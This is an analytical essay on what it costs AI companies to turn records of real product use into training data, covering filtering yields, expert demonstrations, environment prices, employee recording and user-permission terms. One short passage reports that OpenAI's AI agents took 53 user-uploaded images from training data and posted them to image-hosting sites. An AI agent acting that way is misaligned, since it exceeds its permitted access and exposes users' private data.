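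The two cents paid only for the first filter, the trial runs in which a cheap model attempted each task up to eight times. For the tasks this filter selected, Browser Use then ran nine models twice each and had another agent study all 18 attempts, check the facts on live websites and write a scoring guide. It graded the same attempts repeatedly and rewrote, up to three times, any scoring rule that gave inconsistent verdicts. Yue gives no price for this work, but it must cost far more than the filter. The finished product is also a task with a reward, and contains none of the steps that the original user's agent took.

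Yield depends partly on how much a company will spend. *TerminalWorld* (2026) started with 80,870 recordings of command-line sessions and ended with 1,530 validated tasks, or 1.9 per cent. At one stage an AI agent tried to rebuild the software environment behind each of 9,492 recordings and failed for nearly half. In more than 90 per cent of those failures, the agent had used up its allowance of turns or money, or the software running it had crashed. A bigger allowance might have kept some of those recordings in the dataset, at a higher processing cost per session. Companies can save money by running the cheapest filters first. For SWE-Together, Wu and colleagues used fixed rules to reject unsuitable sessions before any language model read them.

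### What makes the records cheap

Records of use are cheaper than contract work only if the product does the task well enough that people want to use it. Customers then produce records as a by-product of getting their own work done. If checking the agent's output takes longer than doing the work by hand, customers will stop using the product, and the company will have to pay testers to use it instead. Those records may still be useful, but they will cost about as much as any other contract work.

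This data is also cheaper when someone else pays for the computing. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) predicted that an agent would soon generate about 500,000 tokens in one attempt at a demanding task. At the paper's price of $15 per million tokens, an attempt costs $7.50, 150 times the processing cost in the example above. A paying customer covers that cost. If a company ran such sessions only to collect data, and 2.3 per cent of them produced a usable record, it would spend about $326 on computing for each one. The company bears some of this cost itself if the product is free or the subscription price doesn't cover heavy use.

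Records are cheaper when the outcome is visible soon. Echo usually tracks a piece of code for minutes or hours before identifying the user's final version. When the outcome appears weeks later in another system, as with the lender's complaint about the analyst's debt schedule, someone has to connect it to the right session. The alternative is to pay a reviewer to judge the work straight away. At $150 an hour, a 20-minute spreadsheet check adds $50 to the cost of a record. If the reviewer has to check every session to find the usable 2.3 per cent, the checks cost more than $2,000 per usable record.

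It also helps if correcting the agent is part of the user's job. A programmer repairs a faulty suggestion because she is responsible for the program and it won't run otherwise. The company gets a skilled person's correction without paying for it or asking her to press a feedback button, which most users of NVIDIA's assistant didn't do. Dong and colleagues recognise that this works best where the user has to reach a correct, working answer. In creative work, the final version may show only that the user was satisfied. A shopper who receives a wrong refund can complain, but she can't repair the shop's database and leave a record of the right steps.

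Finally, the company needs the right to train on the records. Businesses hold many of the execution records missing from the web, but Forethought observes that AI companies currently win these customers by promising never to train on their data. If that promise covers every customer in an industry, the permitted share is zero and the company can't get training records from that industry at any price.

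Code completion comes close to meeting all of these conditions. A financial model for a client might meet only the first two, because mistakes can stay hidden for weeks, the person who finds them may not be the one who fixes them, and the client may forbid training on its accounts.

### When the AI is too weak to use

If an AI system can't yet do a job, customers won't give it that job, so deployment doesn't produce the records that might teach it. Attracting more customers for other tasks doesn't solve this cold-start problem, because a million sessions of code completion contain no examples of someone closing a company's accounts.

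How capable a system must be before people will use it depends on how much trouble its mistakes cause. CodeBuddy's users accepted only about a quarter of its suggestions before Echo, but they could ignore a bad one in a moment. Nobody would use a payroll agent that paid only a quarter of the staff correctly. So developers can sometimes start with a less ambitious product, such as one that drafts a payroll entry for a clerk to check. This gives them records of the drafting and checking, but perhaps not of the rest of the job.

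Reinforcement learning in a training environment can start much earlier, when an agent still succeeds too rarely to be useful to a customer. It does need some successes, because a model learns nothing if every attempt fails. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for Epoch AI. Several said they wanted a model to succeed at a new task in at least 2 to 3 per cent of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128.

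Users sometimes ask for more than an agent can deliver. Leading models perfectly completed fewer than 10 per cent of the harder tasks that Browser Use selected. A developer can use such requests to learn what people want and to set practice tasks, even when the recorded attempts failed. But these requests came from people who already found a browser agent worth trying, and an occupation in which nobody has tried one produces no requests.

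A company can also start with records of another company's stronger model. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Meituan did this for customer service in its food-delivery business. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was already handling conversations, including actions such as refunds and cancellations. Meituan trained a much cheaper model, with 31 billion parameters, on selected records of the existing system's work. It then had the new model handle part of the traffic and trained it on the failures that the new model made.

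For each failure, an external frontier model found the first wrong decision and wrote a correction, which Meituan's system verified. Training then used a form of the self-distillation that Kleine Buening and colleagues tested on chat, but with the diagnosis and correction replacing the user's next message.

| | After the first stage | After five rounds on its own failures | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
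| Test conversations with a confirmed failure | 6.42% | 1.97% | 4.60% |
| User satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 | 4.6 points lower | 1.7 points higher | – |

Training on borrowed records made the model good enough to put into service, but it had more confirmed failures than both GPT-5.4 and the untrained model it started from. Most of the improvement in reliability came from records of its own use. This is better evidence than the experiments on games and rebuilt tasks, because the agent learned from real customers' multi-step cases and Meituan then compared it with a competitor in live use. But the figures are Meituan's own, and the largest gain was on inspection, the same kind of check that had identified failures for training. Accuracy in a separate simulation rose only from 93.0 to 94.1 per cent and remained below GPT-5.4's.

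The records also cost more than it might appear. Customers couldn't supply the corrections, so Meituan needed a frontier model to inspect conversations around the clock. Replacing GPT-5.4 entirely cuts the cost of serving each order by 70.5 per cent, but that figure covers only the cost of running the service. The training method mattered too. Training collapsed when the team used ordinary fine-tuning on a small set of corrections. Another common method produced a model that passed conversations straight to human staff and succeeded in only 15.1 per cent of simulated cases.

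Meituan could start this way only because another company's AI was already doing the job. If no AI does the job, a developer has to start with data from people or simulations.

### What companies pay for expert demonstrations

Project Mercury gives some idea of what it costs to have people create the data. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) reports that OpenAI's contractors earned $150 an hour to write plain-language instructions and build matching financial models in Excel, for transactions such as restructurings and stock-market listings. OpenAI expected one model a week from each contractor. Contractors fixed any problems raised by a reviewer before their work went into OpenAI's systems. Applicants had to pass an interview with a chatbot, a test on financial statements and a modelling test.

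The report doesn't give the hours behind each model. If one takes ten hours, it costs $1,500 before the reviewer's time, about as much as 345 usable logs at $4.35 each. At that price, 100 contractors producing 5,200 models a year would cost $7.8 million. A large developer can easily afford this for one occupation, but it would have to repeat the process for many others and find qualified reviewers for each.

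The 345 logs might not be a better purchase. They might show an agent changing formulas and formatting tables for people who had already planned their spreadsheets, and a model wouldn't learn from that how to build one for a restructuring. A developer can ask a banker to demonstrate exactly the skill its data lacks, including one that no AI system has yet. Demonstrations are therefore most valuable during a cold start, when no logs are available.

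El Chmouri describes instructions and finished workbooks but doesn't mention any recording of the steps in between, so it is not entirely clear what OpenAI receives for the money. If OpenAI keeps only the workbooks, it has bought expert-checked products but no execution records. Recording the contractor's screen would add little to the wage bill.

### What companies pay for training environments

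Barber and Denain's interviews and a report by SemiAnalysis give these typical prices:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task with its scoring | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Exclusive use | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

A copy of a website or an office program can support hundreds of tasks, so a $20,000 copy used for 200 tasks adds only $100 to the cost of each. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies to develop its ChatGPT Agent, which implies a total cost of several million dollars. Coding environments often contain only one task each, but they are cheaper to set up because the developer can copy an existing codebase.

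Logs compare better with tasks sold exclusively to one buyer. A task that costs $500 when its maker can sell it to several AI developers might cost $2,000 to $2,500 if the buyer wants to keep it from rivals. A company usually has exclusive use of its own logs already, but it still has to pay to turn them into tasks.

Spending more doesn't remove the problem of quality. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many copied websites are buggy, AI-written programs that are useless for training. A founder said that experts are fairly easy to find, and that the bottleneck is managing them and checking their work. Peter McIntyre, by contrast, described a shortage of experts, but he was talking about specialists in attacking AI systems, who are rarer than experts in fields such as accounting.

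Mechanize, a company that builds and sells training environments, argues that developers should pay more for them. Its founders' reasoning starts from the cost of practice. Reinforcement learning might make 64 attempts at a task in each training run, and a developer might use the same task in five runs:

500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480

$480 × 5 runs = $2,400

Erdil and colleagues say it makes little sense to spend $2,400 on computing to practise a task that cost $100 to make, because a poor task wastes that computing. In August 2025 they predicted that developers would be paying a few thousand dollars per task within about a year.

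Their estimate is probably high for many tasks. They use the price that xAI charged customers for Grok 4 as the cost of computing. Their reason is that a developer could have sold the same capacity to customers, but that is true only if it had buyers for all of it. If a developer's actual cost were a third of the list price, the total would fall to $800. Many useful tasks also need far fewer than 500,000 tokens. Most of the prices that Barber and Denain heard were below the prediction. Mechanize also benefits if buyers come to see expensive tasks as good value.

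But the argument about wasted computing applies to logs as well. Suppose a developer can buy a task for $1,000 or rebuild one from logs for $5, and will spend $2,400 on practice in either case. The total is $3,400 for the bought task and $2,405 for the rebuilt one. Although the rebuilt task is 200 times cheaper, the developer saves only 29 per cent overall, and that saving disappears if unreliable tests waste a large part of the practice. Records save more money when a developer can train on them directly, as Tencent did with finished lines of code, because the developer doesn't have to pay for dozens of attempts.

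Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025), in *Sweatshop data is over*, add that a simple scoring script can't measure whether an AI would make an effective lawyer or keep a company's servers running reliably. They want full-time specialists to spend months designing environments that cover a whole job. They think even skilled contractors lack the necessary context if they work only occasionally, which would count against an arrangement like Project Mercury's. They also say that developers need these environments until AI can learn from trial and error in the real world as people do, so their case for environments depends on learning from deployment remaining difficult.

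### Recording staff at work

A company that records its own employees already pays for their time, and it doesn't need to hire bankers or build copies of software. Meta tried this in 2026 with its Model Capability Initiative. The Next Web's *Meta is installing tracking software on employees’ computers* describes software that captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots from staff in the United States. Meta wanted its models to learn ordinary computer skills, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts.

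Meta employees at first could not opt out of having their activity recorded, according to Mathur's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). More than 1,800 signed a petition to end the programme. They worried that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that Meta would use their work to build their replacements. In June the company let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes. An engineer then discovered that people across the company could see the collected data, including private conversations. Meta suspended the programme that month, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026), and it was still suspended in September. Meta has said that participation would be optional if the programme returned. The company has not disclosed whether it trained any model on the data.

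The software may have been inexpensive, but the programme lost Meta some of its employees' trust and exposed private information inside the company. Making participation optional would lower the permitted share, and the volunteers might not do the same work as those who refuse. Meta's staff also can't demonstrate most occupations. An AI company that wants to record nurses or insurance adjusters needs other employers' cooperation or has to recruit the workers itself.

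In an article for Forethought, Tom Davidson thinks this could happen quickly if everyone cooperated. He imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing cameras on their heads. After four months, they would have recorded about 300 years of experience per job.

He gives no price, so I use invented wages to illustrate the scale. Paying each worker an extra $1,000 a month would cost $4 million per job, or $2 billion for 500 jobs. Paying full salaries of $100,000 a year would cost about $33 million per job, or nearly $17 billion for 500. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. The higher total is therefore large but conceivable for the biggest developers, though it leaves out equipment, supervision and what employers would charge to take part.

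The estimate depends on a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. Davidson is describing the period after a software intelligence explosion, a hypothesised rapid acceleration in which AI improves AI software inside data centres without matching growth in chips. He expects the resulting AI to be at least as sample-efficient as a person and able to learn from messy recordings. Present methods need far more data, and Transformer's reporting suggests that they can't make good use of raw recordings of experts. Davidson also expects skills specific to one role to take longer, because the AI would have to shadow the one person who has them. If such AI arrives, 300 years of recordings may be more than enough for many jobs. Until then, a developer could pay for the recordings and still have to pay people to cut them into tasks and judge the results.

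### What is permission worth?

AI companies could also buy permission from their customers with free or discounted use. The size of the discount would show what the data is worth to the companies. Suppose a customer who runs 100 sessions a month gets $20 off for allowing the company to train on them, or $0.20 per session. If 2.3 per cent of sessions yield a usable record, permission adds about $8.70 to the cost of each record, four times the $2.17 spent on processing.

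Such a discount would be a poor guide to the value of any one record. A student with a free account may agree to training for a few dollars' worth of use, while a bank might refuse any discount. Most permissions would come from the people who value their data least, and their sessions may not cover the skills the company's model lacks. Yue says that Browser Use holds the rights to use and sell the content behind its tasks, but doesn't say what it gave its users in return.

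The price a business would want for permission to use its data may have little to do with the cost of its software subscription. Davidson points out that many companies regard their private data as their main advantage over competitors. If a company shares that data, an AI developer could sell the company's methods to the rest of the industry. He argues that a developer could still pay more than the company's expected future profits, perhaps in shares, if AI trained on the data created enough value across the economy. He accepts that the gain from such a deal is much smaller today, which may be why companies don't make it. Logs that cost little to collect can therefore be very expensive to license, particularly in the industries whose work is hardest to find on the web.

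## Who may train on the records?

An AI company's right to train on a session depends mainly on the type of account. If an analyst has an agent build a spreadsheet through her personal subscription, most large developers' terms in late 2026 allow the company to train on the session unless she has opted out. If she uses her employer's business plan instead, the company can train on the session only if the employer has agreed.

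### Personal accounts

Anthropic did not train on consumer chats until August 2025, when it announced new terms in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). Users of its Free, Pro and Max plans now choose whether Anthropic may train on their chats and coding sessions, including those in Claude Code. New users choose when they sign up. Existing users had until 8 October 2025 to choose, and after that they could not keep using Claude until they did. The terms cover only new conversations and old ones that users resume.

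Anthropic also keeps conversations for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. A five-year archive lets a developer return to old sessions when its methods improve. For example, it could turn an old request into a practice task long after the model that first attempted it has become obsolete.

OpenAI trains on conversations from personal ChatGPT plans by default. Users can stop this by turning off "Improve the model for everyone", according to *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate setting for additional context from the user's coding environment, which the ChatGPT setting doesn't change. That context could be valuable for training, because missing files were a serious obstacle when Wu and colleagues at Alibaba rebuilt tasks from public logs.

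If someone who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. Google makes a similar exception for feedback on its Gemini chatbot, according to Scripps News. These exceptions give developers access to conversations with an explicit signal of how they turned out, although few people leave ratings.

Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* describes the settings at other companies. Combined with OpenAI's and Anthropic's own pages, it gives this picture for autumn 2026:

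| Service | Training on consumer chats | If the user declines |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | On by default | New conversations stay out of training, and the chat history remains |
| Claude (Anthropic) | User chooses | Storage of new chats falls from five years to 30 days |
| Gemini (Google) | On by default | New chats no longer appear in the history, and Google keeps them for 72 hours |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | On by default, except for voice | Future conversations stay out of training |
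| Grok (SpaceXAI) | On by default, along with public posts on X | Posts and chats stay out of future training |

Opting out of training usually doesn't affect data a company has already collected. Google's human reviewers also read some Gemini chats, which the company can keep for up to three years even if the user deletes their history.

Press accounts conflict on whether Meta's users in the United States can opt out of AI training. Engadget reports that they can't, while people in Britain and the European Union can object through a form. But Scripps News describes a setting called "Help improve our AI" in Muse, Meta's AI agent, and quotes Meta as stating that when the setting is off, the company won't use a person's interactions with Muse, including earlier ones, to develop AI. The direct quotation is better evidence, at least for Muse. Engadget may be describing the older Meta AI chatbot.

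Scripps News reports that no U.S. federal law guarantees a full right to opt out of AI training. Most of these rules are therefore company policies, which the companies can change.

Developers also use their permission to train on these records. OpenAI says in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations. OpenAI doesn't disclose how much of the improvement comes from those conversations.

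### Business accounts

By default, OpenAI does not train on data from its business, enterprise, education and healthcare plans. It also excludes data from its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. Anthropic's 2025 change likewise left out its plans for workplaces, governments and schools, as well as API requests made through Amazon's or Google's cloud services.

OpenAI lets API customers choose to share feedback, test data, fine-tuning data, or requests and responses, and they can do so for a single project. A retailer could share logs from an agent that writes product descriptions but withhold logs from one that negotiates with suppliers. OpenAI would then receive records of the work the retailer considers least sensitive, which is probably already well documented on the web.

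Consumer records may become more useful as agents take on longer tasks. A personal account that connects Claude to a calendar and an email program can produce records that are much closer to execution records than chats are. In July 2026 Anthropic added details about multi-step tasks and connected apps to its consumer privacy policy, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. The revision did not apply to business plans.

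### Storing records without training on them

Developers sometimes need to store business data for safety reasons even though they can't train on it. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep all customers' data from Mythos and Fable, its most capable models, for 30 days to detect new kinds of cyberattack. It promised not to train on the data but still expected the policy to "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", and customers did object.

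In November Anthropic began to release an alternative called enterprise frontier safeguards, which the newspaper Business Standard describes. Business customers must still keep their prompts and the model's responses for 30 days, but they can store them with their own cloud provider and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software occasionally scans the stored data for about 15 minutes, looking for signs of a sophisticated attack. If it finds any, the customer receives an alert with details of the transcript. Anthropic also receives an alert but can't read the transcript. More than 100 customers, including investment banks and law firms, helped develop the system.

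OpenAI lets eligible customers use its most advanced models with no data retention. It is also running an early test of private inference, which would hide a customer's prompts and the model's responses from OpenAI even during processing.

These systems put a technical limit on training where there was only a promise. A company that holds its customers' logs can later ask permission to train on them, or change its terms for future sessions. A company that never had readable logs has no archive to ask about. Anthropic's system leaves the customer with a complete record for at least 30 days, and a bank that wanted to train a model on its own work could keep the logs longer. With private inference, the record would survive only if the customer's software saved it.

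### OpenAI and the security researchers

In October 2026 OpenAI announced an exception to its privacy settings for vetted security specialists in its Daybreak Blue programme. The programme, which the news site Infobae says OpenAI introduced that August, gives them access to models that refuse fewer requests for defensive work, such as finding software vulnerabilities and analysing malware. Individual members had to turn on a stronger form of account protection, and OpenAI promised in *Advanced Account Security* that it would not train on conversations while this protection was on.

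The company then told members by email that, from 29 November, it would use Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even for people who had turned training off. One purpose it gave was better safeguards against cyber misuse. Business and enterprise customers remained exempt.

Many security researchers reacted angrily. Their sessions can contain details of unfixed flaws, often in a client's software. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen* that researchers who have promised a client confidentiality can't contribute such findings to a training set. Other researchers worried that OpenAI would train models to compete with their businesses.

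OpenAI sent a second email promising members a separate way to opt out, with details to follow shortly before 29 November. The company kept the right to use, for safety purposes, conversations that a safety check flags. Fouad Matin, safety lead at OpenAI, then told CyberScoop that members would still be able to opt out. Johnson reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) that Matin also said the data would help prevent abuse of OpenAI's models and that the company would not train on the defenders' work.

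It is unclear what took effect. In early November, OpenAI still warned users on its data controls page that it might use Daybreak sessions to improve its models even when the training setting was off. On 30 November, the day after the planned start, OpenAI did not mention training or a way to opt out on its Daybreak help page.

Customers also have difficulty checking whether their records are used for safety training or other training. Suppose a researcher uses an agent to find a flaw, test an attack and write a repair. The researcher has no practical way to tell whether OpenAI uses the log to train a monitoring program that recognises attacks or to train its main model to find flaws in the same way.

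Researchers already had a reason to worry about AI companies training on their drafts. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had uploaded drafts about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, to Codex. Soon afterwards, OpenAI presented its own proof. OpenAI denied training on their drafts, and Infobae reports no evidence that it did, but the mathematicians could not inspect the training data to check.

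Cornelißen advises teams that use Daybreak for work to move to a business account. OpenAI gave them another reason to move by announcing that individuals would lose API access to Daybreak Blue on 20 November. If professionals move, the attempt to collect their records will leave OpenAI with fewer records for training, because its terms exclude business accounts by default.

### The leaked images

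Permission to train also exposes users to security failures at the developer. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had taken 53 images from its training data and posted them to image-hosting sites, according to Scripps News. ChatGPT users had originally uploaded the images. The links were unlisted, so an ordinary search of those sites would not find them, and most of the images have since been removed. OpenAI declined to say whether they showed real people or were AI-generated.

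OpenAI anonymises users' data before training by removing names, contact details and metadata such as the time and place of a photograph. It said this should make photographs difficult to trace to anyone. But a photograph can show a face, and many professional records are sensitive even without names. For example, a retailer may be recognisable from the number of stores in its unpublished revenue forecast, and a record of an unrepaired flaw in a bank's software is dangerous even without the name of the person who found it.

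The incident involved only 53 images, a tiny part of what ChatGPT users upload, but it matters to a company deciding whether to share its records. The leak came from inside the developer's training systems, and a promise to train responsibly would not have prevented it.

### What the rules leave out

Many of the records that would fill gaps in pretraining data come from organisations whose accounts developers exclude from training. A hospital's billing office and an insurer's claims department, for example, are likely to use business plans. Some freelancers, owners of small firms and employees whose companies haven't bought a business product do comparable work on personal plans. Their records contain professional work, but little of it involves a large organisation's internal software and approval procedures.

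Some of these users also can't give meaningful permission. If an accountant uploads a client's books through a personal account, she can accept the AI company's terms for herself but may have no right to accept them for the client. A developer that wants to avoid such material has to detect and remove it, which further reduces the number of usable records.

These rules restrict programming less because many programmers work on public code or use personal subscriptions, and AI companies can record their own engineers. The rules therefore widen the gap between programming and jobs that AI companies neither do themselves nor see in consumer accounts.

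Developers can learn from business customers without training on their records. A customer might report that an agent keeps confusing two kinds of invoice, and the developer could pay experts to create examples of both. NVIDIA's team did something similar when it generated synthetic examples from a few real errors. This works when someone can describe the problem, but a description won't contain the many small decisions in an execution record.

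### Could developers buy the records?

If an insurer's staff are unusually good at spotting fraudulent claims, an AI that learned from their work could give the same skill to every other insurer. Davidson proposes in an article for Forethought that a developer pay more than such an advantage is worth. Whether a developer could afford this depends on how much it could earn from the trained AI elsewhere.

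Suppose, with invented numbers, that better fraud detection earns the insurer an extra $20 million a year, all of which it would lose if its rivals caught up. A developer expects to earn an extra $60 million a year by selling the trained AI to the rest of the industry. Any payment between $20 million and $60 million a year would leave both better off. But if the developer expects only $5 million because the AI still makes so many mistakes, no payment would be acceptable to both.

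Even a profitable sale might not happen. Davidson notes that chief executives may want to keep running their own business, or may hold out for a larger share of the profit. The insurer's bargaining position would depend on how many companies have similar records. If the developer needs records from only one insurer, each has a reason to sell before a rival does. If it needs records from all of them, the last one to agree can demand a very high price.

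Both sides would also struggle to value the records in advance. The developer can't estimate how many are usable without examining them, and the insurer may not want to reveal its methods before it has been paid. They could start with a small sample, but if only a few sessions in a hundred are usable, they won't learn much from it about rare and difficult claims.

### A model for one company

Davidson finds another arrangement more convincing, in which the developer would fine-tune a model on the insurer's records under an exclusive agreement, and the resulting AI would work only for that insurer. The insurer would keep its advantage, which would now depend on an AI model as well as its staff.

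Meituan's customer-service model shows that training for one company can work, although Meituan did the training itself and started with millions of customers. A smaller firm would have far fewer records, and even NVIDIA collected few ratings of its in-house assistant. Davidson accepts that an AI will learn more slowly from one company's data than from many companies' combined data. He also assumes a future AI that needs much less data than current models.

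An exclusive agreement would help the customer more than it would help the developer's general model. If ten insurers each paid for a private model, all ten might get a better claims agent, while the general model sold to everyone else would still lack those skills. An eleventh insurer would have to start from its own records. Deployment could then automate much of an industry without any single model being trained on records from all of it.

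The company also has to trust the developer to keep the data separate, and Davidson lists distrust as one reason such deals might fail. Some recent contract terms have not helped build that trust. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* describes a service that shows businesses how they appear in ChatGPT. OpenAI revised the service's terms in November 2026 after lawyers objected that businesses might be giving up unrelated legal claims. One lawyer said that under the revised terms a business could still sue for damages, but gave up the right to seek a court order to stop OpenAI using certain customer data. The service is not a source of execution records, but a company that fears losing its trade secrets would care about that right, since money may not repair the damage once a model has learned them.

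Customers could reduce how much they have to trust a supplier by keeping the lessons outside the model. In the banking experiment by Tablan and colleagues, rules written by one model also helped another. A company could own a store of such rules and take it to a new supplier, although the agent would still have to send the relevant rules to the supplier's model during use.

Employees may also object to helping train a system that could replace them, which was one of the complaints about Meta's recording programme. Davidson mentions that legal barriers could delay some uses of customers' data, but he is sceptical that they will. He adds that companies may be slow to adopt the technology, as they often are.

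He expects agreement in the end mainly because of competition. Once one insurer has a much cheaper claims department, its rivals will find it hard to keep refusing. This argument is persuasive for industries where customers can easily switch, provided the AI works well enough to give the first company a large advantage. A public hospital or a tax office faces much less of this pressure and often holds more sensitive records.

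### Product owners and model owners

The company that runs a product often doesn't make the model behind it. When a programmer uses an OpenAI model inside Cursor, Cursor's editor can record which changes she accepts and which she later deletes. OpenAI receives the requests through its API and, by default, can't train on them. So the company with the better evidence of the outcome may not have the stronger model.

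Cursor responded by developing Composer, which it trains partly on users' reactions. Cursor may not need its own model to have written the original suggestions. A method like Echo learns from the code the programmer finally kept, so it could collect useful examples while another company's model provided the suggestions. OpenAI and Anthropic, which already had models, built their own coding products, Codex and Claude Code, which give them direct access to users on personal plans.

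After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced on 28 August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. SpaceX also owns the developer of Grok, so the purchase put a popular coding product under the same owner as one of OpenAI's competitors. Commercial rivalry could explain OpenAI's decision even if the company had no concern about training data.

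The decision could still affect who collects the records. Programmers who prefer OpenAI's models may leave Cursor, and Cursor would then lose their reactions as well as their subscription fees. OpenAI would give up API revenue but very little training data, since its default terms already kept it from training on those requests. It could gain data if those programmers moved to Codex on personal accounts. A company that depends entirely on another developer's model has less protection than Cursor, which can fall back on Composer.

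A company that owns the product still needs its customers' permission to train on their records. A law firm that forbids OpenAI to train on its documents will probably demand the same promise from a smaller company that sells it legal software. But a product company may find it easier to offer terms that its customers accept, because it knows their work and can ask for specific records. It could then sell training tasks to model developers, as Browser Use says it has the right to do, though a buyer might use them to build a competing product.

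## Does wider use improve models enough to widen use further?

A company that owns a product and may train on its records can hope for a feedback loop in which the records improve the model and the better model attracts more use, which produces more records. Dong and colleagues, who built Echo at Tencent, describe this as a self-reinforcing "strategic moat", a barrier that keeps competitors out. Records improved CodeBuddy's suggestions, but the team doesn't report that better suggestions brought in more programmers.

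Even if wider use improves models and better models attract more customers, the loop can be too weak to matter. If ten times as many records make a model slightly better, and a slightly better model wins slightly more customers, those customers will add little to the next round of training. Simple algebra shows how strong both effects would have to be to matter.

### A simple model of the loop

The model below is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let D be the number of usable records a company has collected, E the model's error rate and U the amount of use. Suppose that errors fall as records accumulate, that use rises as errors fall, and that new records arrive in proportion to use:

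E ∝ D^(−b)

U ∝ E^(−g)

dD/dt ∝ U

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and dD/dt is the rate at which records arrive. The exponent *b* measures how much records help the model, and *g* measures how strongly people respond to a better model. Putting the first line into the second gives U ∝ D^(bg), so

dD/dt = k·D^(bg)

where *k* is a constant that includes the permitted share and the usable yield. The behaviour of the loop depends on the product *bg*.

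If *bg* is below 1, the number of records grows roughly as t^(1/(1−bg)), where *t* is the time since collection began. Records keep accumulating, but their percentage growth slows every year. If *bg* is exactly 1, records grow exponentially, by the same percentage each year. If *bg* is above 1, the percentage growth keeps rising, and the formula reaches infinity on a particular date. For example, if *bg* is 1.2 and records start out growing at a rate of 50 per cent a year, that date is ten years away. Growth would slow before then, because the product would run out of people and tasks.

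If *b* = 0.1 and *g* = 2, halving the error rate quadruples use. Even with this strong response, *bg* is only 0.2, so D grows as t^1.25. When the elapsed time doubles, the company has about 2.4 times as many records, and its error rate falls by about 8 per cent. A company with a million records after one year would have 13.5 million after eight, and its error rate would have fallen by 23 per cent in those seven years.

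Most of that improvement would have happened without any feedback. If use had stayed constant, doubling the elapsed time would have doubled the records and cut errors by 6.7 per cent. The loop adds only another 1.6 percentage points. Other values give very different results:

| *b* | *g* | *bg* | Growth in records when elapsed time doubles | Fall in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 (no feedback) | 0 | 2 times | 7% |
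| 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 2.4 times | 8% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 4 times | 13% |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 5.7 times | 41% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 | 1,024 times | 50% |

If *b* is 0.1, exponential growth requires *g* to be 10. Halving the error rate would then have to multiply use by 1,024, and very few products have room to grow that much.

Products often gain users for reasons other than better models, such as a lower price or a deal to preinstall them on new phones. If total use doubles every year for such reasons, the stock of records also doubles, and errors fall by 6.7 per cent a year. The error rate then takes ten years to halve, by which time use has grown about a thousandfold. If the improvements also increase use, the error rate halves every eight years instead.

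The constant *k* has a fairly small effect on the error rate. A company that doubled its usable yield, or persuaded twice as many customers to allow training, would make the whole process run twice as fast. But with *b* = 0.1 and *g* = 2, its error rate at any given date would be only about 8 per cent lower than otherwise.

The most important value to get right is *b*. In an interview quoted in The Noisy Channel's *Google's Chief Economist Hal Varian Talks Stats 101* (2009), Varian pointed out that the accuracy of a measurement improves with the square root of the sample size, so a company needs four times the data to get an estimate twice as good. He was arguing that data gives a large search engine only a modest advantage. But in the model above, a square root means that *b* is 0.5, which is just enough for exponential growth when *g* = 2.

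His rule describes measuring a single fixed quantity, such as the share of people who click on a link. A model that does office work has to learn thousands of things, many of which rarely appear in its records, so its overall error rate will probably fall more slowly. Nobody has measured *b* for records of agents' work. In Echo's test of data volume, scores rose, but the test covered one programming language and measured text overlap, not errors in completed tasks.

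### What the formula leaves out

The formula's largest omission is coverage. It treats every record as more of the same, although some show the model a kind of task it has never seen. With *b* = 0.1, another thousand records of a task that already has a million would cut the error rate on that task by 0.01 per cent. The same thousand records would cut it by 6.7 per cent on a task that had only a thousand before. If wider use keeps bringing in new kinds of work, the company keeps adding tasks on which errors fall quickly at first. The product's total value could then keep rising quickly even though returns diminish on each task.

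This version of the loop best fits Reed's argument about missing coverage. But it requires use to spread to new tasks, which the cold-start problem can prevent. A product with ten times as many customers may also just get ten times as many requests to fix the same kind of bug.

Customers' response isn't constant either. Where mistakes are costly, as with a payroll agent, a product might win no customers until its error rate fell below a very low level. Its *g* would be close to zero for years and then briefly very high. *bg* could then exceed 1, and the product could spread quickly through an occupation before running out of employers to sell to.

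Long tasks can have a similar effect. If an agent makes a fatal mistake in 2 per cent of steps, and mistakes are independent, it completes a 100-step task about 13 per cent of the time. Halving the rate of mistakes raises this to about 37 per cent, which might be enough to make the agent a viable product. With *b* = 0.1, however, halving the rate takes 1,024 times as many records. The 8 per cent reduction that the loop achieved when the elapsed time doubled raises the completion rate only to about 16 per cent.

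As agents improve, the number of records may also grow more slowly than use. Jackson and colleagues at Cursor report that Composer's interactions are still fairly short, and they expect future agents to work for hours before a user looks at the result. Each hour of work would then produce fewer reactions, but they expect each reaction to be more informative because the user would be judging a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.

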